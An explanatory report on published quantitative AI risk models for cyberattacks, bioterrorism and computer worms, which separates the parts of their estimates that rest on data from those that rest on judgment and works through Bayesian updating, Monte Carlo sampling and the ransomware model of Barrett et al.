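# How much of published quantitative AI risk models rests on data and how much on judgment

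## What a quantitative AI risk model contains

A quantitative AI risk model estimates how likely AI is to contribute to a particular harm and how large that harm would be. Most published models concern misuse, such as cyberattacks or epidemics that people cause with the help of an AI system. Others concern AI systems that escape human control. The result may be an expected yearly loss in dollars, a yearly probability of the harm, or the probability of a catastrophe by a given date.

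Interest in these models has grown along with regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods and that there is no consensus on them. Much of the work so far comes from a few research organizations, including SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

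Righetti (2025), for instance, estimated in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that certain AI capabilities could raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Some of the inputs behind such figures are measurements or counts, and others are judgments by experts or by the authors. The final figure resembles a measurement and does not show the proportions.

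### From a scenario to a number

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks in risk modeling. Scenario building sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm. Risk estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, model misuse with four factors: the number of people or groups who carry out a type of attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts because AI can affect them differently. It may draw in newcomers who previously lacked the skill, and it may let existing attackers work faster. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk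 of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malicious programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. They use three factors for each class of attacker: whether it is capable of an attack, whether it is willing, and what the damage would be. They favor short models partly because simple forecasting models tend to match or beat complex ones when data are sparse.

An invented case with three factors shows the arithmetic. Suppose that criminals try to break into the hospitals of one region 40 times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $3 million. The expected loss is then:

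40 × 0.05 × $3 million = $6 million a year

This is the model's *headline number*, the figure people quote from it. If the criminals gain access to a capable AI system, and attempts rise to 60 a year and the success rate to 10% while the damage per success stays the same, the expected loss becomes $18 million. The original $6 million is the *baseline*, the model's estimate of risk either without AI help or without further AI progress. *Uplift* is the increase in attackers' success, number or reach from access to an AI system. Here AI multiplies attempts by 1.5 and the success rate by 2, so the loss triples, and the added or "marginal" risk is $12 million a year.

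Multiplication also gives the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, provided that each step's probability assumes success at the step before. When there are alternative routes, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail. If two independent ways into a hospital work with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%.

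The baseline differs from model to model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., December 2025) applies the SaferAI method to nine types of cyberattack. Its baseline is a world in which attackers get little or no benefit from AI. Halstead and Righetti assume only that AI stops improving, so their baseline includes whatever help AI already gave attackers. A threefold uplift therefore means something different in the cyberattack models than in the worm model.

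### Ranges, priors and expert elicitation

Modelers seldom know a factor well enough to give it a single value, so they usually give it a probability distribution. They combine these distributions with *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws one value for each factor, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution for the headline number.

In the hospital case, attempts might range from 20 to 80 a year, the success rate from 1% to 15%, and the damage from $1 million to $10 million, with the earlier figures as the most likely values. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $200,000 a year, and multiplying the three highest gives $120 million. Independent draws will almost never produce either extreme, so most simulated results fall in a much narrower range.

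The ranges also change the expected loss. For quantities such as costs, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, whose mean is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, all divided by six. Applying that formula to all three hospital factors gives means of about 43 attempts, 6% and $3.8 million, and an expected loss of roughly $10 million instead of $6 million. The expected loss rises without any new information about hospitals, because the upper end of each range is farther from the most likely value than the lower end is.

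The resulting interval in the SaferAI models expresses uncertainty about the average loss. It doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year, which readers can misunderstand. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk where rare, extreme losses make up much of the harm, and they recommend modeling those losses separately.

A *prior* is the probability distribution that a modeler assigns to a quantity before taking the data in question into account. The range of 1% to 15% for successful break-ins would be a prior if the modeler had set it before looking at this year's hospital records. Bayes' rule could then combine the prior with those records. Two modelers with different priors will usually reach similar estimates when records are ample, but each will stay near his or her prior when records are thin. Priors therefore matter a great deal for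 harms that have rarely or never occurred.

*Elicitation* means asking people for their judgment under a set procedure. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after learning what others in the group think. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi process. Experts estimate alone, discuss their answers, and estimate again, and the organizers combine the second set of estimates. For each quantity, every expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds.

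Many studies also use *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record in past forecasting tournaments. They may give their own estimates or, as in the SaferAI work, question the experts about their reasoning. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. Murray et al. and Barrett et al. therefore also experiment with "simulated experts" by prompting a language model to answer as cybersecurity specialists with various backgrounds.

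### Five kinds of input

Jackson and colleagues sort the inputs of risk models into experimental data, historical data and expert judgment. Dividing the last two further helps trace a headline number to its sources. Historical data can be a count of the event in question or a rate from another kind of event, and a judgment can come from a panel following a protocol or from the author alone.

An *observed frequency* comes from counting real events. Halstead and Righetti, for example, draw on a record of major computer worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, from which a modeler can calculate attacks per year. Such counts mostly inform the baseline. Murray and colleagues judged incident reports that involve AI too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and Jackson and colleagues note that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.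 The record is incomplete even for ordinary cybercrime, because attackers publish little and mostly about their successes, while calculating a success rate requires data on failures too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that a cybersecurity panel can consult decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, while a biosecurity panel has no comparable record of attacks and must reason about events that have not happened.

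A *measured proxy* is a measurement on an AI system or its users that stands in for a real-world quantity. One example is a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. In the trial, 5.2% of novices with language models and the internet completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial measured bench skills in a supplied laboratory, but a risk model needs the number of people who could produce a dangerous virus, so someone has to decide how the trial result bears on that number.

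When there are too few cases of an event to estimate its rate, modelers may use a *reference-class figure*, the rate of a different but supposedly similar kind of event. Righetti constructed reference classes from other domains for parts of a bioterrorist attack that have no precedent. For example, to estimate how often police would stop a would-be attacker who engineers viruses, a modeler might use the interception rate for plots with other weapons. Even if that rate is based on excellent records, the modeler still has to judge whether the two kinds of plot are similar enough.

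An *elicited estimate* comes from people who answer under a set procedure. It can supply one factor or the whole answer. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked biology and biosecurity experts and generalist forecasters directly for the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic, and then for the same risk if AI systems had reached various capabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, covered 24 types of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm over five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Elicited estimates depend partly on data, since experts look at incidents and test results before they answer. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgments without such material to calibrate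 on.

A *stipulated value* is one that the modelers set themselves. Sometimes it is a hypothetical test result on which the whole model depends. Halstead and Righetti assume a study in which access to frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop "elite exploits", the powerful attack code that a major worm needs, within three months. Their estimate of added damage is conditional on that result and does not include the probability that it occurs. Other stipulations are easier to miss. Barrett et al. sometimes set preparatory steps of an attack at a 100% success rate and account for failed preparation by reducing the number of attempts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) based his entire estimate on stipulated values, assigning his own rough probabilities to six premises.

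### Why a benchmark score is not yet data about harm

Benchmarks, which are standardized sets of test tasks for AI systems, are the most plentiful kind of measured proxy. Barrett et al. use two, one of which, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles like those in security competitions. To calculate risk at the then-current state of the art, Barrett et al. used a result in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the Cybench tasks.

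That percentage measures how a model performs under test conditions. It doesn't measure who obtains the model, what they want, how well their targets defend themselves, or what a successful intrusion costs, all of which also affect losses from cybercrime. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat benchmarks as evidence of whether a capability exists, but as poor evidence of how likely or how damaging its use would be. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model and say its outputs should be in units of likelihood and harm.

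The SaferAI method uses expert elicitation to link benchmark scores to real-world risk. Experts suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate a factor in the risk model, such as the probability that a criminal group succeeds at a given step, assuming attackers have that system. Repeating this for about five tasks of rising difficulty produces a curve from benchmark performance to real-world risk. A new benchmark score determines which point on the curve to use, but the shape of the curve comes entirely from the experts or simulated experts. The benchmarks can also fail to test a relevant skill directly. Barrett et al. say that neither of their benchmarks directly covers social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access, so they had to assume that the scores carry some information about it.

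In the hospital example, a modeler might report that the success rate doubled from 5% to 10% because an AI system's score rose from 20% to 55%. The two scores would be measurements, but the doubling would be a judgment.

### The main models

The headline numbers below cover different harms over different periods, and several apply only if AI has a capability that the model assumes, so comparing them does not show which risks are larger.

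| Model | Date | Harm | Headline number | Who supplied the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | April 2021, updated May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% | The author |
| Williams and colleagues | July 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year at baseline, 1.5% given hypothetical AI capabilities (median expert) | 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters |
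| Righetti | 2025 | Epidemic from an attack by an individual or very small group | 0.15% a year at baseline, 1.0% given stipulated AI capabilities | The author; six experts and five superforecasters gave their own estimates in review |
| Barrett et al. | December 2025 | Yearly economic loss from nine types of cyberattack | No single figure; losses above baseline in seven of nine scenarios with the best AI of the time | The authors for the baseline, with expert review; nine human experts for uplift in one scenario; simulated experts for uplift across the set |
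| Halstead and Righetti | 2026 | Economic damage from the first major data-damaging worm attack | Roughly $1–10 billion a year above baseline, given the stipulated AI capability | The authors, and 17–21 experts and superforecasters per survey wave |

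## How to trace a headline number back to its sources

A headline number comes from a formula, so anyone who has the inputs can work backward from it using three calculations. *Log attribution* divides a change in the result among the inputs that changed. The *share of spread* is the part of the result's uncertainty that comes from inputs set by judgment. The *replacement test* swaps one of those inputs for another defensible one and recalculates the result. The interpretation of all three depends on whether the modelers used a formula to correct their judgments with data on past events, or only consulted the data while forming those judgments.

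### Log attribution

In the invented hospital case, access to AI multiplied attempted break-ins by 1.5 and their success rate by 2, so the expected loss tripled from $6 million to $18 million a year. The additional attempts alone would have added $3 million, and the higher success rate alone would have added $6 million. The remaining $3 million of the $12 million increase arises only when both changes happen together, so the increase is hard to divide between the two factors in dollars.

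Logarithms remove the difficulty, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If factors x₁, x₂ and so on multiply to give the result R, then:

log(new R ÷ old R) = log(new x₁ ÷ old x₁) + log(new x₂ ÷ old x₂) + …

Each factor's share of the change is its term divided by the total. For the hospitals, attempts account for log 1.5 ÷ log 3, or 37%, and the success rate for log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%. Damage per break-in stayed the same, so its share is zero. A factor that fell would have a negative share. Barrett et al. derive the same logarithms using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

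Because the factors multiply, a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold, whether that factor was guessed or carefully counted. If the estimated damage per break-in is ten times too high, the expected loss is too, however good the police records of attempts are.

Log attribution divides up the difference between two estimates, such as the baseline and an estimate for a world with more capable AI, or one group's estimate and another's. It cannot break down the $6 million baseline on its own, because the logarithm of 40 attempts a year differs from the logarithm of 3.3 attempts a month, so the shares would depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit.

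Some models do more than multiply their inputs. Halstead and Righetti calculate the chance that at least one of five classes of attacker releases a worm, so the tenfold rule applies only to a factor that multiplies the whole result, such as damage. If two classes have yearly attack probabilities of 10% and 20%, doubling the smaller one raises the combined probability from 28% to 36%, a factor of about 1.3.

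Righetti adds up three groups of people: biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, holders of science and engineering bachelor's degrees, and everyone else. In the AI scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people come from the two groups without doctorates, whose members are less likely to attempt an attack, so the average willingness among capable people falls. An attribution that used only the totals would show a drop in willingness that occurs in none of the groups. The calculation for a model of this kind therefore has to start within each group.

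### The share of spread

Log attribution shows where a change came from, but a factor can leave the change untouched and still make the result very uncertain. The share of spread covers this. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the logarithm of the result is the sum of the variances of the logarithms of the factors, so:

share of spread from judgment = sum of Var(log x) over the judged inputs ÷ Var(log R)

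Suppose police records give the number of attempted break-ins to within a factor of 1.2 in either direction, insurance claims give the damage to within a factor of 2, and experts estimate the success rate to within a factor of 3. If each range covers 90% of the probability and each distribution is lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), the variances on that scale are proportional to the squared logarithms of 1.2, 2 and 3, which are 0.03, 0.48 and 1.21. The experts' estimate therefore accounts for 1.21 ÷ 1.72, or 70%, of the total variance.

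In this example, the 90% range for the yearly loss extends a factor of 3.7 in each direction. Perfect police records would barely narrow it. Knowing the true success rate would reduce it to a factor of about 2, so a modeler with money for one more study should spend it on measuring that rate.

One of the calculation's three weaknesses when applied to AI risk models is that judged inputs are often correlated. An expert who thinks highly of AI may give high values for every factor, which makes it hard to divide the spread among the factors. Barrett et al. preserve these correlations by drawing all the factor values in each simulation run from the same expert. They measure each factor's contribution with Borgonovo indices, which compare the distribution of total risk before and after fixing that factor.

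Another weakness is that the width of a range is also a judgment. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, which makes judgment look less important than it is. When judgment accounts for a small share of the spread, the data may be good, or the experts may have expressed little doubt.

Values fixed at a single number add no spread to an estimate, even when the estimate depends on them. Halstead and Righetti's entire estimate of added damage rests on a hypothetical hacking study that they stipulate, yet the study contributes none of the spread.

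### Replacement, and what a record can correct

The replacement test doesn't rely on anyone's stated confidence. It compares two runs of the same model:

prior sensitivity = headline number with the replacement ÷ headline number with the original

To estimate willingness, Halstead and Righetti asked how likely it is that, within a year, at least one team of about ten experienced criminal hackers would release a data-damaging worm if it could. Their own median was 4%, the experts' was 60% and the superforecasters' was 90%. With capability held fixed, the probability of an attack by these teams is 15 times higher with the experts' figure than with the authors', and more than 22 times higher with the superforecasters'. For hobbyist hackers the three medians were 99%, 90% and 99%, so it hardly matters whose estimate the model uses. The effect on the headline number also depends on how much of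 the total risk each class of hacker contributes.

Changing only the shape of a distribution is a much weaker test. When Halstead and Righetti replaced lognormal distributions with beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, median expected damages typically changed by less than 20%. Both shapes fit the same judged percentiles, so the swap left those judgments unchanged.

Replacement becomes more informative when the input also has a record of past events, because the record can pull different priors toward the same answer. The standard case is an event that occurs independently at a constant but unknown rate of λ a year. A modeler describes his or her initial uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, which has a shape a, a rate b and a mean of a ÷ b. The record consists of n events in T years. For each possible λ, the Poisson formula gives the probability of that record, which statisticians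 call the *likelihood*. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

prior: proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

likelihood: proportional to λ^n × e^(−Tλ)

posterior: proportional to λ^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

The posterior, which is the distribution after taking the record into account, is again a gamma distribution. Its shape is a + n and its rate is b + T, so its mean is:

(a + n) ÷ (b + T)

In the formula, b is a number of years of imaginary experience. A prior of (1, 4) has the same effect as having already watched for four years and seen one event, and a prior of (1, 100) the same effect as having seen one event in a century. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency. The weight of the data is T ÷ (b + T), the real years divided by the total of real and imaginary years.

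| Record | Prior (a, b) | Prior mean, per year | Posterior mean, per year | Weight of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events in 16 years | (1, 4) | 25% | 15% | 80% |
| 2 events in 16 years | (1, 100) | 1% | 2.6% | 14% |
| No events in 25 years | (1, 100) | 1% | 0.8% | 20% |
| No events in 25 years | (1, 1000) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |

Two events in 16 years is also the record of major data-damaging worms that Halstead and Righetti count from 2009 to 2025. The observed frequency is 12.5% a year, and the two priors give posterior means that differ by a factor of almost six. A record a hundred times as long, with 200 events in 1,600 years, would bring them to 12.5% and 11.8%. (These percentages are average numbers of events per year. At a rate of 15%, the chance of at least one event in a given year is slightly lower, about 14%.)

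When no events have been observed, the estimate depends largely on the prior. The two priors in the lower half of the table differ by a factor of ten, and the resulting estimates still differ by a factor of eight. The probability of 25 years without an event is 78% if the true rate is 1% a year and 98% if it is 0.1%, so such a record can hardly distinguish the two rates. It does count against high rates, since at 12% a year the probability would be only 5%. Murray and colleagues make the corresponding point about biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. Below that bound, the estimate depends on judgment.

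A strong prior can come from data rather than judgment. A course example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how often a nuclear plant loses power from the grid. The prior has a shape of 1.58 and a rate of 43.96 years of reactor operation, and the plant's own record is one event in 9.2 years. Combining the two gives a posterior mean of 4.9% a year, compared with 3.6% from the prior alone and 10.9% from the plant's record alone. The prior has 83% of the weight, but it comes from a published study of blackout risk at nuclear plants.

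### Forward sampling is not updating

Monte Carlo simulation carries uncertainty from the inputs to the result, but it does not by itself adjust the inputs to fit past events. Drawing inputs from distributions set by judgment, with no later correction, is called *forward sampling*. *Updating* adds a step that compares the draws with a record of past events, for example by weighting each draw by how probable it makes that record.

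The record of two events in 16 years shows the difference. The probability of exactly two events in 16 years is 27% if the computer draws a rate of 12.5% a year, and 1.1% if it draws 1%. Updating therefore gives the 12.5% draw about 25 times as much weight. With a prior of (1, 4), the weighted average is 15%, as in the table. Without the weights, the average is 25%, the mean of the prior, and more draws would only estimate that mean more precisely.

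Most of the main AI risk models appear to sample forward from distributions set by judgment and never compute a likelihood, so they involve no Bayesian updating. Barrett et al. call their procedure "forward Monte Carlo sampling". They represent each type of cyberattack as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's distribution depends on the variables that feed into it. They only sample forward through these networks, although Bayesian networks can also be used for updating. A benchmark score only selects which of the experts' distributions the computer samples from.

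Barrett et al. chose beta distributions partly because they are "conjugate priors" for probabilities of success, so a count of successes and failures could update them as easily as a count of events updates a gamma distribution. Their procedure doesn't include this update. Murray and colleagues call Bayesian statistics a standard tool for revising beliefs as evidence arrives, but their general method doesn't include an update either. Its six steps end with fitting distributions to the estimates and sampling from them.

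Halstead and Righetti compare their model with the observed frequency of worms but do not use that frequency as an input. The simulation uses judgments of capability, willingness and damage. But when respondents' direct estimates of total yearly damage were about ten times higher than the historical record implied, Halstead and Righetti called those estimates implausible and gave more weight to other methods. This resembles updating, but they chose the weights themselves.

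Righetti also appears to sample forward, choosing a distribution for each factor after weighing statistics, case studies and survey answers. The survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked directly for yearly probabilities, so respondents did any updating on past epidemics in their own heads. Carlsmith multiplied probabilities he had assigned himself, without formally updating them on data.

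A forward-sampled model can still contain a lot of data. A modeler who knows of two events in 16 years can center a distribution on 12.5% a year by hand, and the result may be close to what Bayes' rule would give. But the modeler chooses how much weight to give the record, and a reader can't calculate that weight from the published distribution. The model also won't reflect new events until someone revises the inputs.

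This omission matters most in the baselines for common cybercrime, where yearly records exist, although they are incomplete and past rates may not hold once attackers change their methods. It matters less for a harm that has never occurred, because the update would leave the prior mostly unchanged. For an AI capability that does not exist yet, there is no record from which to compute a likelihood, so judgment is unavoidable.

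### Why a factor is not a source

Risk modelers usually attribute their results to factors such as the number of attackers or the success rate. That helps a defender decide what to protect, but it doesn't show how much of the result rests on data, because one factor can combine several kinds of input.

Suppose the police in the hospital case recorded only a 1.2-fold rise in attempts, and the modeler multiplied it by 1.25 to allow for attempts that hospitals did not report. Together these give the 1.5-fold rise used above. The doubling of the success rate came from experts' predictions.

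| Step | Change | Share of the log change | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts | × 1.2 | 17% | Observed frequency |
| Allowance for unreported attempts | × 1.25 | 20% | Stipulated value |
| Success rate | × 2 | 63% | Elicited estimate |

The number of attempts still accounts for 37% of the change, but only 17% of the change comes from a count, and the other 83% comes from judgment. Classing the number of attempts entirely as data, because it begins with police records, would more than double the data's apparent share.

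Righetti's estimate of how many biologists with doctorates could afford to attempt an attack starts with US statistics on new doctorates, about 2,600 a year. Righetti multiplies these by 16 effective yearly cohorts, by 0.6 for the fraction with enough money, and by 3.5 to extend the figure to the rest of the world. The product is about 87,000, which Righetti rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources. Righetti rates the evidence for the number of actors as high, and the count of degrees is solid. The later multipliers also draw on data, including wealth surveys and national shares of research spending, but Righetti decided how to adjust and combine them. An error in any multiplier would carry through to the result.

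A single source can also supply several factors. Halstead and Righetti report separate results for experts and superforecasters, but both use Halstead and Righetti's own damage range of $1 billion to $150 billion because the survey did not ask respondents for one. Changing that range would therefore change both results. The overlap is greater in the SaferAI work. In eight of the nine scenarios in Barrett et al., every estimate of uplift came from one language model answering as five different experts, with one human specialist checking for implausible values. Barrett et al. found that no single factor drove the increase in risk across the nine scenarios, but this does not show that the estimates behind the result are independent.

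## The nine cyberattack models built on benchmarks and expert estimates

The nine models in Barrett et al. range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's top cyber unit. The others cover data theft with purchased passwords, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power utilities. Each model estimates expected yearly losses in three cases: a baseline in which AI gives attackers little or no benefit, a case in which they use the best AI of October 2025, and a "saturated" case in which AI can reliably solve the hardest benchmark tasks in the model.

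Barrett et al. chose the scenarios with four cybersecurity experts and kept only those in which they expected AI to give attackers a noticeable advantage. The nine are therefore a poor guide to the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse. They are more useful for tracing where the inputs come from, because Barrett et al. published the full working for one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

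### The pilot workshop

The method began with a two-hour online workshop. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds at one step of an attack on a large company, creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put that chance at 25% without AI, and the experts started from this figure. They then looked at five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts gave a new probability, assuming it was the hardest the group's AI system could solve.

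The experts estimated a success rate of 30–35% with the AI systems of the time and 40–65% with a system that could solve the whole benchmark. These estimates came from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The experts worked in two groups with the same baseline and task descriptions, but the groups' estimates diverged. On the fourth task, which took the fastest humans about four hours, three members of one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60% for the success rate, more than double the baseline. Two members of the other group both gave 33%, about a third above the baseline. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The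 other group thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model.

Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap". They conclude that more hacking puzzles won't narrow it, and recommend trials that directly measure how much AI helps an attacker. They also used a Bayesian method to fit a smooth curve through the experts' estimates. Those estimates are the only data in the calculation, so the curve summarizes the panel's views and doesn't draw on any record of attacks.

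### What the ransomware baseline rests on

For the baselines of the nine models, Barrett et al. gathered figures from news outlets, government agencies, police, security vendors and consultancies. Most of the figures cover the previous two to three years, which Barrett et al. consider an advantage because few attackers were using AI then. But they define the baseline more strictly, assuming that no AI system an attacker has can solve even the easiest benchmark task in the model. To support this, they cite GPT-4o's score of 12.5% on Cybench in May 2024, but a system with that score does solve some tasks. Several inputs to the ransomware model also come from surveys published in 2025. The baseline may therefore already include some help from AI, which would make the estimated uplift too small.

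One expert reviewed each finished model, and Barrett et al. typically accepted the suggested changes. They acknowledge that a reviewer who starts from a completed model may stay close to its numbers.

The ransomware model describes groups of about ten criminals who break in through a flaw in an internet-facing application, steal data, encrypt the victim's files and demand payment. It has 16 baseline inputs.

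| Input | Most likely value | What it rests on | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | An assumed total, reduced by assumed and published shares | Mixed |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | A choice among three rough calculations | Stipulated value |
| Finding a target | 100% | Defenders can't prevent scanning | Stipulated value |
| Preparing tools | 100% | Defenders have no influence on it | Stipulated value |
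| Getting in | 60% | Reasoning about typical defenses | Stipulated value |
| Running malicious code | 50% | Share of companies with detection software | Stipulated value |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | Share of companies with multi-factor login | Stipulated value |
| Mapping the network | 85% | Reasoning about weak monitoring | Stipulated value |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | Surveys of backup practices | Stipulated value |
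| Collecting data | 90% | Share of small businesses that encrypt data | Stipulated value |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 90% | Reasoning about outgoing traffic | Stipulated value |
| Sending the data out | 85% | Reasoning about weak monitoring | Stipulated value |
| Encrypting files | 80% | Share of backups that fail | Stipulated value |
| Victim pays | 30% | Two firms' reports on ransom negotiations | Observed frequency |
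| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | A survey figure, scaled up with an older ratio | Mixed |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | A survey of victims | Observed |

Two of the 16 inputs come almost directly from reports of real attacks, and two combine such reports with assumptions. Barrett et al. set the other 12 themselves. None of the 16 comes from a formal elicitation or from a test of an AI system.

Many of the 12 stipulated values are accompanied by a statistic that measures something else. For example, Barrett et al. chose 90% as the rate at which intruders succeed in collecting data, and they cite a report that only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data. That suggests an intruder can usually collect readable files, but it doesn't measure how often intruders succeed.

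Barrett et al. estimate the number of criminal groups by combining published figures with their own assumptions. Ransomware services rent their software to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks. One such service, LockBit, had 193 affiliates at its peak, so Barrett et al. assign 150 to each of three leading services and 50 to each of five others, for a total of 700. They assume that about a third of these are ten-person groups, round the result down to 200, and assume that 40% of those go after companies of the right size. They then reduce the number to about ten using two published figures: 40% of attacks involve a second form of extortion, and 29% begin with a software flaw.

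Even the published figures involved a choice. Barrett et al. chose the 40% figure over reports that 83% to 96% of ransomware cases include data theft, though these reports may count cases without encryption. Using 83% instead would roughly double both the number of groups and the expected loss.

Barrett et al. found no usable record of attempts per group, because the available reports either count only successes or seem to include every scan and phishing email. They instead estimated the yearly number in three ways. The working time of a ten-person team gave about 150 attempts, known successes per criminal divided by an assumed 10% success rate gave 350, and the number of attempts needed for one ransom payment a month gave 400. They settled on 200, giving more weight to the estimate from working time.

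The 10% does not match the rest of the model, where the probabilities of the technical steps multiply to 6.4%. With 6.4%, the last two calculations would give about 550 and 625 attempts, both above the model's 95th percentile of 500. A larger problem is that most of the data on known successes are counts per affiliate, and Barrett et al. treat an affiliate as one person in this calculation but as a whole group elsewhere. If an affiliate is a group, the 350 becomes 35.

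Multiplying the most likely values gives the baseline:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Barrett et al. compare part of this result with a real total. In the model, 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms, which scales up to about $600 million for an assumed 3,000 criminals. That is fairly close to the $813 million in worldwide ransom payments that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024, which makes a very large error in the ransom total less likely. But the comparison tests only the product of the model's estimates, so an overestimate of the number of attempts could offset an underestimate of their success rate. It also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the modeled loss.

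### From a test score to a point on the curve

The benchmark scores are the only measurements of AI systems in the nine models. Barrett et al. had to process them before use because the experts' estimates apply to a system that can solve a given task and every easier one, while real systems solve some hard tasks and fail some easy ones.

Cybench tasks can be ordered by difficulty using the fastest human solving time for each. Anthropic reported a score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 of the 42 tasks. Barrett et al. counted the five tasks that Anthropic had not run as failures, which lowered the score to 48%, and assumed that Claude could solve the easiest 48% of tasks. Two other ways of reading the results led to almost the same point on the curve.

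BountyBench required more judgment. It consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and Barrett et al. use the mode in which the AI system must find the flaw itself. The benchmark has no reliable order of difficulty, so they had a language model rank the 47 tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check a subset. The best system with published results, an OpenAI coding agent, had solved five tasks within three attempts each. Those tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st.

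Barrett et al. added the difficulty ranks of the five tasks the system had solved and got 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14. The five successes are data, but the model's input, that attackers' AI can solve tasks 1 to 14, comes from a conversion rule that Barrett et al. devised. They call the procedure imperfect.

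The human experts had considered only five tasks from each benchmark, so their version of the model uses the nearest easier task of those five. For BountyBench, Barrett et al. chose a task that they rank 13th in one passage and 16th in a table. If 16th is correct, the task is above the cutoff, and Barrett et al.'s rule would have selected the 3rd-ranked task instead.

Each factor in the ransomware model depends on only one benchmark. BountyBench informs the number of groups, their attempts, and the early steps of the attack. Cybench informs the spread through the network, the encryption, the extortion, and the damage. Some of these pairings are weak. Barrett et al. say that neither benchmark is ideal for ransom negotiations, and that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either. They use Cybench there because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and the quality of the encryption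 may affect a victim's willingness to pay.

### Nine experts and five personas

Barrett et al. approached 43 cybersecurity experts to help link the benchmark tasks to the risk models. Nine took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario. The ransomware model has ten factors that AI might change, with five benchmark tasks for each, so each expert had to answer 50 questions in each of the two rounds of the IDEA protocol.

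Barrett et al. say they had "no objectively verifiable data" connecting benchmark scores with uplift, so the experts had to rely on judgment. When they discussed the number of criminal groups, some argued that technical skill is not the main barrier, because LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin and AI doesn't provide money or a reputation among criminals. Others expected newcomers to reuse old ransomware code without joining a service. A higher score on BountyBench would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how criminals organize themselves.

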